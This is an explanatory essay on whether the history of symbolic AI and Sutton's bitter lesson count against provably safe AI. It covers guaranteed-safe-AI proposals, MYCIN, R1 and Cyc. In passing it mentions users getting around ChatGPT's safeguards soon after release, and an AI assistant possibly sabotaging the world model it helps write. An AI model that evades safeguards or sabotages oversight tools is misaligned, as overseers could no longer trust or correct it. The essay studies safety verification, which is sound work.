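# Symbolic AI, the bitter lesson and doubts about provably safe AI

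## What do advocates of provable safety propose, and what history is held against them?

Advocates of provable safety, a research programme within AI safety, want a powerful AI system to act only after a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the action, or the program that carries it out, meets a written safety requirement. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argued that this is the only path to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people) that guarantees human control. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a paper by seventeen researchers, named and defined the wider family of such proposals. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), which grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, included the idea in a broad research agenda. Many machine learning researchers still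 expect the programme to fail.

Tegmark and Omohundro want machines that make DNA to order to run only with a proof of safety. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing tool, took this to mean that the machine must verify that each DNA sequence is harmless to humans. Hatfield-Dodds objected in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that this would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists do not even know what much of the RNA in the human body does. Omohundro replied that the proposal was far smaller. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a "gatekeeper" between the AI and the machine would let only those through.

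A list is easy to put into logic, but a theory of which molecules harm people may be impossible to formalise for now. The sceptic had some reason, though, to think the proposal required such a theory. Tegmark and Omohundro had described design software that would not make anything without a proof that the product was safe for humans, and Dalrymple and colleagues' own sketch of a DNA-screening system includes a model of how molecular structure relates to disease.

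Some versions cover much more than DNA. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie describe an architecture by David "davidad" Dalrymple, the lead author of the 2024 paper. Language models close to human-level ability would write a formal model of the world that includes all human knowledge, and people would check it line by line. To a sceptic, this is a plan to describe the world in logic, and AI researchers have tried something similar before. They built expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists to a narrow task, and ontologies, formal lists of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. Both lost ground to systems that learn from data.

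### Rules and weights, tests and proofs

Expert systems and hand-built ontologies are forms of symbolic AI, in which programs manipulate explicit symbols and rules, mostly written by people. A self-driving car built this way might contain a rule such as "if there is a traffic cone ahead, treat the lane behind it as closed". Somebody chose the concept of a cone and decided what the car should do when it sees one, and anyone who reads the code can find and change the rule.

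A learned system has no such line. Its developers run a neural network on many examples while an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters, or weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another. *where the bitter lesson ends* (geohot, 2024), a blog post by the founder of the driving-software company comma, argues that human DNA contains no reference to traffic cones and people learn about them from data, so a driving program should not mention them either. The drawback is that nobody can read what the network has learned. *AI and World Models* (Worden, 2026) gives the example of a weight of 0.95423 from unit 3478241 to unit 985635. Billions of such weights together replace the cone rule, and no single one of them is about cones.

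Worden, who wants provable guardrails around neural networks, illustrates what testing leaves open with a program that multiplies whole numbers by looking up the answers in an enormous table of unknown origin. Suppose testers try 120 pairs and get the right answer each time. Worden says they have learned only that the program works for those 120 pairs. That is a little too strict, because if the testers drew the pairs at random, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about one answer in forty is wrong for pairs drawn the same way. But they cannot tell which answers are wrong, and somebody who wants the program to fail will look for them. The testers also cannot try every pair. Two 32-bit numbers make about 18 billion billion pairs, which would take nearly 600 years to test at a billion a second.

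Suppose a program multiplies *n* by *m* by starting from zero and adding *m* a total of *n* times. After no rounds, the running total is 0 × *m*. If the total after *k* rounds is *k* × *m*, one more addition makes it (*k* + 1) × *m*. So after *n* rounds it is *n* × *m*. This argument covers every case, including those no tester would ever reach. Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning with full rigour, usually with software checking each step, to prove mathematically that a system, as modelled, has a stated property in every case the model allows.

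The proof above is correct for the program as modelled, with whole numbers that can grow without limit. But on a machine whose 32-bit registers wrap round when they overflow, the same program multiplies 65,536 by 65,536 and returns zero.

Advocates accept that drawback because they think testing has a worse one. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. Even that is generous, because a car that fails once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without failing about 37 percent of the time. The estimate also holds only while road conditions stay the same. If human drivers get used to autonomous cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the test no longer reflects the conditions the car faces. Testing is even less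 reliable against deliberate attack. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that combine three components to give a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes whether the system, or one of its outputs, meets the specification relative to the world model, and produces a certificate that others can audit. In the modest version of the DNA case, the world model describes which molecule the machine makes in response to a given command, the specification requires the molecule to be on the board's list, and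 the verifier checks a proof that the command will produce a listed molecule.

The definition also allows guarantees weaker than a yes-or-no proof, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that bound that becomes reliable as the computation runs longer. Advocates differ widely in how much they promise. In an earlier talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark sets the goal of making harm impossible "according to the laws of physics". Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 paper, denies that the approach promises complete safety and presents it as safety engineering for certain well-understood domains, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

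However strong the guarantee is, it holds only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues quantify this with a simple bound. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps, and the verifier has proved a plan safe relative to the model. The plan is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in ten thousand, this bound is about 90 percent over a thousand steps and about 14 percent over twenty thousand. The true probability may be much higher, but a flawless proof does not raise the bound.

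The specification can also be wrong. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether they built the system right, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. The *Singapore Consensus* uses the same definitions. A proof provides only verification. If the biosafety board mistakenly lists a dangerous sequence as safe, the gatekeeper will let it through with a valid certificate.

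Hatfield-Dodds considers this close to fatal. Hatfield-Dodds argues that it only replaces the problem of showing that an AI is safe with the problem of showing that the world model matches the world, and that the time would be better spent asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least lets other people inspect them. Both points seem partly right. How useful the inspection is depends on how large the model is and whether anybody can really read it.

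### What the proof is about

Part of the disagreement arises because a proof can be about either a neural network's weights or its output. Suppose a network proposes sequences for the DNA machine. A proof about its weights would show that no input can lead it to propose an unlisted sequence, but would require reasoning about billions of parameters at once. A proof about its output would show that one proposed sequence is on the list. Each new proposal would need a new proof, but nobody would have to understand how the network works.

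Hatfield-Dodds first argues against trying to prove things about a network's weights. Even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far larger than anything verification tools can usefully handle, which is the same problem as with the 32-bit multiplier on a larger scale. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers simplifies the analysis, but the conclusions then don't apply to the actual network. Worden, who advocates provable safety, agrees, saying that the only way to find out what a large network will do with an input is to run it.

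The leading advocates mostly concede this objection. Omohundro accepts that proofs about the weights of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, are not practical, and gives this as the reason for putting a gatekeeper between the network and its actions. Ammann largely agrees about the weights but considers the objection irrelevant, because the guarantees were never meant to be about large models. Tegmark would not deploy the network at all. In his scheme, set out in *Provably Safe AI* (2025), a person writes the specification, the network writes an ordinary program and a proof that the program meets the specification, and a small checker, about 300 lines of Python, confirms the proof.

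The division is less clear than those replies suggest. The definition in the 2024 paper covers proofs about an AI system as well as proofs about its output. In the architecture that Kolly and Segerie describe, the verifier has to certify a neural network trained inside the world model to carry out a strategy. Some researchers also work on proofs about networks directly. AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) is a podcast interview about one such line of work, which uses an understanding of a network's inner workings to prove how well it performs. The objection about weights therefore applies to only some designs.

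### The argument from history

None of Hatfield-Dodds's objections depends on what happened to symbolic AI. They would stand if nobody had ever built an expert system. The historical argument is a separate one, and in its plainest form it has four steps:

1. Knowledge that people wrote into AI systems by hand has lost, again and again, to methods that learn from data and computation.
2. Formal world models and safety specifications are knowledge that people write by hand.
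3. So they will probably lose too.
4. So people who want AI to be safe should put their effort elsewhere.

Step one rests on the record of expert systems and hand-built ontologies, and on what Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, called the bitter lesson in 2019: general methods that exploit growing computation end up beating methods built on human knowledge. Step three is a forecast from a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the odds for a new one. The word "lose" in that step is ambiguous. It could mean that nobody ever finishes an adequate world model, or that somebody does and the resulting system is so slow and limited that competitors ignore it. Step four follows only if some other kind of safety work also offers more for the same effort. Even Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to remain one of the approaches pursued.

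The most contested part of the analogy is step two, the claim that world models and specifications are hand-written knowledge. Some advocates come close to accepting this claim. Worden holds that a world model must be built from symbolic AI or conventional software, not a neural network, because otherwise nobody could prove anything about it. Dalrymple and colleagues trace their three-part architecture to the General Problem Solver, a landmark symbolic AI program that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon described in 1961.

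But the same paper reserves hand-written models for settings that engineers know well or can control, such as aircraft controllers. For systems that deal with human users or the world economy, the paper doubts that people could write an accurate enough model and expects machines to learn or generate one. Ammann adds that the bitter lesson counts against hard-coded heuristics and in favour of learning and search, which would power the AI assistants that help to write the models. Ammann does not want to automate the job fully, because errors or sabotage by the assistant could then slip into the model, so human experts would still direct the writing and audit the result. The four steps do not specify whether a model counts as hand-written if a machine drafts it and a biologist reads it line by line.

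## Why did expert systems and hand-built ontologies stall?

The claim that hand-written knowledge keeps losing rests largely on programs from the 1970s and 1980s. Sutton argues that growing computation overtook them. The people who built the programs gave more specific accounts of what went wrong. MYCIN advised doctors on infections and did as well as specialists in a blinded test, but it never went into routine use. R1, later renamed XCON, worked out how to assemble computers for Digital Equipment Corporation and reportedly saved the company tens of millions of dollars a year. Cyc, an attempt to write down common sense, had still not reached its goal after about forty years.

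### MYCIN

In 1972 physicians and computer scientists at Stanford began work on MYCIN, a program to advise doctors, who often have to choose an antibiotic before a laboratory has identified the bacterium. The project's leaders later edited an unusually candid account of it, Buchanan and Shortliffe's *Rule-Based Expert Systems* (1984). Its opening chapter, *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, divides an expert system into a knowledge base, which holds the rules and facts, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case.

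MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978, along with about 1,000 facts in tables, and it could consider 120 organisms. Six doctoral dissertations came out of MYCIN and related programs, and people who were not working for a degree put in at least as much effort as the doctoral students.

*Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) traces a consultation from its one goal rule: if some organism requires treatment, list the drugs that might work and pick the best. To find out whether an organism requires treatment, the program looks for rules with that conclusion and finds one about organisms associated with significant disease. It then looks for rules about significance and finds one about organisms from a normally sterile part of the body. The program has no rule for inferring where the sample came from, so it asks the doctor. AI researchers call this backward chaining,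 because the reasoning runs from the goal back to the data. As a result, the program mostly asks only for facts that some rule needs.

### A MYCIN rule worked by hand

One of MYCIN's rules concerns the Enterobacteriaceae, the family of bacteria that includes *E. coli*. If an organism stains gram-negative, is rod-shaped and grows in the presence of oxygen, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" that it belongs to this family. The expert who supplied the rule gave it a strength of 0.8. MYCIN attached such a number, called a certainty factor, to every rule and conclusion. Certainty factors run from −1 (certainly false) to +1 (certainly true), and 0 means no evidence or balanced evidence.

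In Shortliffe's example, the program holds that the organism is gram-negative with certainty 1.0, rod-shaped with 0.8 and aerobic with 0.6. The rule needs all three conditions, so the program takes the lowest value, 0.6, and multiplies it by the rule's own strength:

0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48

Now suppose that a second rule, using other evidence, supports the same conclusion with certainty 0.4. MYCIN combined two positive values *X* and *Y* with the formula *X* + *Y*(1 − *X*), which gives

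0.48 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.688

The second rule closes 40 percent of the gap the first one left. The order makes no difference, since starting with 0.4 and then applying 0.48 also gives 0.688.

This conclusion can serve as a condition in another rule. If a third rule requires an organism of this family and has a strength of 0.7, its conclusion gets a certainty of 0.688 × 0.7, or about 0.48. Certainty drops with each link in a chain and rises when separate chains support the same conclusion. If a condition's value is 0.2 or lower, the program treats the condition as false and skips the rule.

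### As good as the specialists, and unused

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose the cases. MYCIN, five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed for every patient from the same written summary, and the researchers added the treatment the hospital had actually given. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them, or that one of the prescribers was a computer.

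The raters found MYCIN's prescription acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65 percent. The five faculty members averaged 55.5 percent, and the student got 30 percent. MYCIN covered every treatable pathogen. Four of the doctors (two faculty members, the fellow and the resident) missed one each, and the student missed three.

 

MYCIN scored only two ratings out of 80 above the best faculty member, so the trial shows only that it matched the specialists. Specialists also disagreed so much that outside experts rejected the average Stanford specialist's prescription almost half the time, and anyone who writes rules for such a field has to decide whose judgement to encode. And because people had written the case summaries, the trial didn't test whether MYCIN could pick out the relevant facts about a patient without help.

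*Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* explains why MYCIN's builders never took it onto the wards. Most doctors were content with how they already chose antibiotics. To use MYCIN, they would have had to find a terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions, many about laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. This could take 30 minutes to an hour when the machine was busy. Two of the project's medical experts were also leaving, money for more rules was hard to find, and the builders wanted to work on something new. From late 1978, MYCIN was used only for demonstrations and student projects. Within five years, new antibiotics had made its rules out of date.

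Little of this has to do with rules themselves. The same group later built ONCOCIN, a rule-based program that helped doctors manage chemotherapy, and Stanford's cancer clinic put it into limited use in May 1981. It replaced a paper form that the doctors already had to fill in, and using it took them five to seven minutes. Its builders could also take much of the knowledge from written treatment protocols.

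### R1

Digital Equipment let customers choose from hundreds of parts for its VAX computers, so almost every order was different, and somebody had to check that the parts would fit and work together. The company had tried several times to automate the job with conventional software and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University took on the problem in December 1978 and describes his work in *The Formative Years* (1981).

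R1 worked forward from the order. Its working memory held a description of the parts and the half-finished layout, and each rule paired a situation with an action. For example, if R1 was placing a certain kind of terminal connector and had found a slot for it, the next step under one rule was to check for panel space. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with three possible paths at each step on average. The rules were detailed enough to pick the right path each time, so R1 hardly ever had to search.

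R1's prototype had about 250 rules and took three person-months to build. By September 1979 R1 had about 750 rules and descriptions of 420 components. Six experts then checked its work on 50 real orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of the mistakes involved finer details than the company's human configurers dealt with. R1 went into regular use in January 1980, after less than one person-year of work.

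Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a teaching page, reports that by 1986 XCon had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 percent accuracy and was saving about $25 million a year. A course text from the University of Auckland gives the company's figure as about $40 million a year, against a development cost of "many millions". Both savings figures are estimates, but even the lower one would pay for a large team.

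R1 grew to at least 2,500 rules, and Middlesex University notes that it later needed expensive rewriting. *A Short History of Configuration Technologies*, by Hotz, Felfernig and colleagues, places model-based configurators after rule-based ones like R1. In these, people describe the parts and the constraints between them, and a general procedure looks for a valid arrangement. So in product configuration, one kind of hand-written symbolic program replaced another.

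### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the everyday knowledge that expert systems lacked. His staff wrote general facts in a logical language, and an inference engine derived further facts from them. A well-chosen general rule can replace a huge number of specific ones. For example, with 10,000 categories of living things, stating separately that no mouse is a moose, and likewise for every other pair, could take about 50 million statements. The staff could instead write one rule: two categories have no members in common unless one is known to contain the other.

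Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that a person-century of work had produced about 100,000 concepts and a million handcrafted axioms. Yuxi Liu's later history of the project, quoted in *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025), gives totals of about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years. Lenat had predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge, Cyc would start to learn by reading and running its own experiments. Liu concludes that this never happened.

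The totals fit that conclusion. Lenat's figures work out to about 10,000 axioms per person-year, and Liu's to about 15,000 assertions. The two may not count the same things, but the rate should have risen far more if the system had begun to teach itself.

Cyc's performance is harder to measure than MYCIN's or R1's because it had no single task. Cyc did find customers, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. Even after three decades of work on general knowledge, the developers had to add new information and build a new interface for the project. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but admits he never managed to use it.

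### Getting knowledge out of experts

*Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN book, calls knowledge acquisition the "critical bottleneck" in building expert systems. Specialists can treat a patient without being able to state the rules they follow. The MYCIN team found that experts explained their knowledge best when they saw the program get a case wrong and could say what it had missed. McDermott worked the same way, and a conversation about a mistake usually produced several new rules.

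Writing an expert system's rules takes a lot of experts' time, and the MYCIN team found that experts had less time to give as the subject grew more complex. Different experts also used different concepts. The team had no tool to reconcile them, so it put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent. The team considered having a program read medical articles, but simplifying an article enough for the program took as much thought as writing the rules. It did not have the resources to try learning rules from cases.

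### Brittleness

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, once told MYCIN that a sample of amniotic fluid had come from a male patient, and the program accepted this. It had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but evidently nothing that connected the source of a sample with pregnancy. Its builders admitted that they knew of no safeguard against malicious or ignorant users.

A doctor would catch errors that MYCIN missed, because a doctor knows why the rules hold and MYCIN's rules left out most of the reasons. "Streptomycin can cause deafness" is a causal claim, while a finding that one hospital's *E. coli* patients include unusually many left-handed people is probably due to chance. MYCIN stored both kinds of association in the same form. When a case fell outside its rules, the program had no underlying explanation to reason from.

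*Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited* explains why the obvious remedy, modeling the causes, was impractical. For much of medicine, not enough is known to build even moderately accurate models. Where good models exist, as for blood circulation, they need more detail than a clinic can supply.

### Rules that affect each other

MYCIN's designers wanted people to be able to add or change each rule on its own, but the way the program combined certainties made this difficult. Suppose two weak rules each support streptococcus with certainty 0.1. Together they give 0.19, just below the 0.2 threshold, so the program ignores the organism. A third such rule raises the total to 0.271, and streptococcus becomes a candidate for treatment. The new rule may be reasonable by itself, but its author has to know about the other two.

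When two of R1's rules fitted a situation and one used all the other's data and more, R1 applied the more specific rule. A new special case could therefore override an older rule without anyone changing the older one. With 250 rules, about 31,000 pairs might interact; with 750, about 281,000; and with 2,500, more than three million. Most pairs never apply to the same situation, especially since McDermott grouped the rules by subtask. He found new rules easy to add in the first year, but laborious rewriting came later, when the system was much larger.

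Rules also age. New drugs overtook MYCIN's, and a company that keeps releasing new parts has to keep describing them.

### Weak handling of uncertainty

MYCIN's certainty factors looked like probabilities but also reflected how dangerous it would be to ignore a possibility. The system's builders could not get doctors to supply the separate numbers a proper calculation would need. They later conceded that their attempt to justify the method from probability theory was flawed, and *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* showed that the original definition was inconsistent with the formulas for combining them.

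The combining formula also counts overlapping evidence twice. A high fever and a high white cell count may both reflect the same severe infection. If each supports a conclusion with strength 0.5, the formula gives 0.75, even if the second finding adds almost nothing to the first. Ten rules of strength 0.4 raise any conclusion above 0.99. MYCIN's developers handled this manually by grouping related findings into single rules or lowering their strengths.

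This weakness did not stop MYCIN from matching the specialists, because it only had to sort likely organisms from unlikely ones, and four or five levels of certainty were enough for that. The weakness would matter much more in a system that had to give a trustworthy number.

### The frame and qualification problems

A program that reasons about actions needs a way to represent what each action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes named this the frame problem in 1969. Suppose a household robot has a rule that moving a cup to the table puts the cup on the table. The rule does not mention the kitchen door, so the robot cannot deduce that the door is still closed afterwards. The programmer can add a statement that moving cups does not affect doors, but almost every combination of action and fact needs a similar statement. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, that could mean nearly 100,000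 statements.

Logicians found a more compact way to write this. In Raymond Reiter's 1991 version, each fact needs only one statement: the fact is true after an action if the action made it true, or if it was already true and the action did not make it false. But the programmer must list every action that can change each fact. If the list omits that the dog can open the door, the robot can prove that the door is closed when it is actually open.

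The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition an action depends on. Turning the key starts a car if the battery is charged, there is fuel in the tank, nobody has put a potato in the exhaust pipe, and so on indefinitely. A program can instead assume that the car will start unless it has information to the contrary. Cyc's rule about categories of living things works this way. The drawback is that a new fact can overturn an old conclusion, whereas in ordinary logic adding axioms never invalidates a proof.

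MYCIN and R1 largely avoided both problems because of their tasks. MYCIN assessed a patient at a single point in time, so it did not have to predict how the patient would change. R1 kept each fact in memory until a rule changed it, which was safe because nothing else changed the layout. R1 still faced a small version of the qualification problem. McDermott noted that handling special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic task. With 420 components, though, the exceptions were few enough to write down.

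### Narrow successes and the case for Cyc

*Major Lessons from This Work* lists the features that make a problem suit a MYCIN-like program, including a fixed set of possible answers, a limited vocabulary and a scope narrow enough for people to finish the knowledge base in reasonable time. McDermott thought R1 had been lucky in this respect. He believed Digital would probably never have adopted R1 if he had started with its older PDP-11 computers, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer constraints. According to Wyatt, a medical computing researcher at University College London, the MYCIN work helped to start a thriving commercial sector in expert systems. Some narrow systems clearly worked and paid for themselves.

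Cyc tried to encode common sense, which has no clear boundary. Nobody could say when the collection was complete, and every new application could require facts that nobody had thought to enter.

One defence of Cyc is that it was too small. Two thousand person-years over four decades averages about 50 people, and $200 million is about $5 million a year, which is modest for an attempt to write down what everybody knows. By Liu's figures, each assertion cost about $7, so even ten times as many would have cost only about $2 billion. The argument has some merit as far as money goes, but it would be more convincing if Cyc had become much easier to extend as it grew. There is little sign of that in the Cleveland Clinic project or the slow rise in output.

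Another defence is that critics judge Cyc by the wrong goal. In Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*, Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, credits it with techniques for reasoning at scale, representing context and organising hierarchies. He says these techniques have affected most people's lives. Late in life, Lenat argued for combining a system like Cyc with language models. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, praises him as the first person to try really hard to make symbolic AI work. Cyc may well have been worth building for these reasons, but it failed to meet the goal Lenat had set, which was a machine that would learn for itself.

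### A checklist of causes

These questions can be put to any system that depends on written knowledge:

1. Scope: is there a point at which the knowledge base is complete?
2. Acquisition: can the people who have the knowledge state it, do they agree, and how long will it take to write down?
3. Brittleness: what happens when a case falls outside what the authors foresaw?
4. Upkeep: how much existing material must somebody recheck when a rule or the world changes?
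5. Uncertainty: do the numbers have a clear meaning, and do they allow for overlapping evidence?
6. Frame problem: have the authors listed everything that can change each fact?
7. Qualification problem: have they listed every condition on which an action's result depends?
8. Adoption: will the people who are supposed to use the system have a reason to, and can they fit it into their work?

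## What does the bitter lesson claim?

Richard Sutton gives a much broader account of why hand-written knowledge loses than the builders of expert systems did. He works in reinforcement learning, which studies systems that learn by trial and error which actions earn a reward. His short essay *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation end up the most effective, "by a large margin". Its evidence comes from chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and it never mentions expert systems or Cyc.

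### The four cases

Most computer chess researchers once hoped to win by giving their programs a human understanding of the game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching enormous numbers of move sequences on special hardware. The researchers who had relied on chess knowledge objected that brute force was not a general strategy, and that people did not play that way.

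In Go, researchers put even more effort into using human knowledge to avoid search. Search succeeded there too, about 20 years later, in combination with learning. The winning programs played against themselves and learned to estimate which player was likely to win from a given position.

In the 1970s, DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract into their programs. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a sequence of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to produce each sound. The statistical programs won. Deep learning later did much better, with less built-in knowledge and far more data.

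Early vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges, or for shapes made by sweeping a cross-section along an axis. Later researchers designed methods such as SIFT to find distinctive points in an image. According to Sutton, modern neural networks use none of these methods. They use only convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image, and a few assumptions about which changes to an image do not matter.

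Sutton's explanation is the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan as if the computation available to them will stay constant, and if it did, adding knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, much more computation becomes available. The knowledge-based program is often too complicated to take advantage of it, and the researchers have become attached to their approach. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that symbolic methods were so important for so long because scarce computation forced people to simplify. A traffic light simplifies driving in the same way, because drivers would otherwise have to predict the path of every car near the junction.

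### Search, learning and symbols

Sutton thinks two methods, search and learning, can keep improving with more computation, seemingly without limit. Search means trying possibilities and comparing the results, and learning means adjusting a system to fit data or experience.

Neither of these excludes symbols. Deep Blue represented every chess position explicitly and used the written rules to work out the legal moves. IBM's engineers tuned much of its position scoring by hand, with advice from grandmasters. By most definitions it was a symbolic program, and it is Sutton's first example of the approach that won. He opposes building in people's ideas about how to solve a problem.

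Sutton has since put this more loosely. In Patel's September 2025 podcast interview *Richard Sutton*, he contrasted search and learning with "human-enabled systems like symbolic methods". He said that search and learning, which AI researchers used to call "weak" methods because they lacked human knowledge, had "just totally won". The contrast is fair if "symbolic" means expert systems, but misleading for a program that searches through chess positions or the steps of a proof.

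### When does the general method overtake?

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose two programs take the same test every year, and the test has no maximum score. The hand-built program starts at 60 points and gains 5 a year until it levels off at 80. The general program starts at 20 and gains 5 points each time the available computation doubles, which happens every two years.

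After four years, the hand-built program leads by 80 to 30 but has stopped improving. Anyone who judged the two approaches then would probably back the hand-built one. The general program started at 20, so it needs 60 points to reach 80, which takes 60 / 5 = 12 doublings, or 24 years from the start. By then the teams have 4,096 times as much computation as they started with.

The crossing point depends on the plateau:

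| Plateau of the hand-built program | Doublings needed | Growth in computation | Years until the scores are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 1,024 times | 20 |
| 80 | 12 | 4,096 times | 24 |
| 90 | 14 | 16,384 times | 28 |

Raising the hand-built program's plateau by 10 points delays the general program's catching up by four years and quadruples the computation it needs. The general program would never catch up if the hand-built program kept gaining 5 points a year, or if the general program's own gains stopped below the hand-built program's plateau.

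So the argument relies heavily on the plateau, which nobody knows in advance. Sutton's evidence that hand-built methods level off comes from four fields, which he chose because general methods had won there. He does not count the fields where they had not. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised machine learning models, criticises both sides of this debate for relying mostly on assertion and isolated demonstrations, and it describes Sutton's argument as historical. The history is still good evidence, since these were major problems and the losing side included many capable people, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for hand-written knowledge in general.

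Timing also matters, because somebody who needs a working program in year five should choose the hand-built one, much as Digital Equipment did with R1.

### A pattern, career advice or a law

People read at least three different claims into the essay. One is a historical generalisation that, in the fields Sutton describes, methods that used more computation overtook methods that relied on human knowledge. Another is career advice that researchers should work on methods that will improve as computers do. The strongest is a law that an AI system with any structure built in by people will eventually lose to one without it.

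The text mainly supports the historical generalisation. Sutton says he bases the lesson on historical observations, and he draws the career advice from them. He writes that time spent on one approach is time not spent on the other, and that researchers should build in only the "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity. This advice is for people who want more capable AI. It may or may not suit people who want to limit what an AI can do.

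Sutton does not treat the bitter lesson as a law, so it would be odd for readers to do so, although some of his sentences sound like one. He writes that "the only thing that matters in the long run is the leveraging of computation". But he also says that human knowledge and computation need not conflict, although in practice they usually do, and he accepts that the best vision networks still have convolution built in. When Patel asked whether the lesson would still apply once AI could do AI research, Sutton called it "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" and said it might not hold for the next 70 years.

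A cruder version of the claim has spread anyway. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) traces the popular belief that "Scale Is All You Need" to the essay, and argues that scale is necessary but cannot alone explain recent progress. Sutton seems to agree. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, he said that AI needs "fancy algorithms", provided they improve with more computation rather than more human input.

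*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the lesson but distinguishes domain knowledge from specialisation. As computation grows, people need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts protein folding, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins. A narrow system can therefore be consistent with the lesson.

If the bitter lesson is a law, the argument against provable safety succeeds, because world models and specifications have human knowledge built in and will therefore lose to more general methods. A historical generalisation would give only a reason to expect trouble, and that reason is weaker the less provable safety resembles chess or speech recognition.

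### Brooks's reply

Within a week, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (Brooks, 2019) that machine learning still relies on human ingenuity, but in different places. People design the network, choose the training procedure and label the data. Convolution is also a human idea, built into networks because somebody realised that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network that had to learn this from scratch would need far more computation.

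Brooks also describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with a few pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would not make this mistake, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network had never learned to recognise colours reliably under different lighting, even from tens of millions of images. Brooks says that labelling enough extra images to teach it would build in knowledge just as much as writing a colour-correction stage by hand.

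Brooks's other objections concern money, power use and slowing hardware progress. Training was becoming too expensive for university departments. A self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Some computer architects were reporting that the doubling time for computation on a chip was growing from one year to twenty. In the toy example, a doubling every twenty years would delay the crossing point from 24 years to 240. Brooks concludes that researchers should compare the total cost of each solution, including human effort.

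The point about convolution is correct, but it weakens Sutton's argument less than Brooks suggests, because Sutton had already mentioned convolution as one of the few things that vision networks keep. Later vision models based on transformers dropped most of it and did at least as well when trained on enough images. The forecast about computation has held up poorly. Improvement in chips did slow, but companies bought far more of them and designed new ones for neural networks, so the computation used for the largest models kept growing fast.

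The argument about moving the work is stronger, though the amount of work also matters. A researcher can describe convolution in a paragraph and use it for every kind of image, whereas Cyc's staff had to write millions of statements. One commenter on Brooks's post said the trick is to encode knowledge that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, and anyone who writes a safety specification faces the same difficulty.

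### Clear goals and scarce annotators

Breunig pointed out in *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* (August 2025) that the fields Sutton uses as examples all have goals that are easy to measure. A chess program wins or loses, and a transcript either matches the recording or doesn't. Most organisations struggle to define what they want even roughly, and a system that optimises a poor measure will exploit the measure's flaws. The economist Brad DeLong, in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, similarly thinks that the lesson holds for problems that resemble search and learning, and that nobody has worked out how far that class of problems extends.

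If Breunig is right, the lesson applies to fewer cases, but writing specifications is no easier, because a vague goal is hard to turn into either a training signal or logic.

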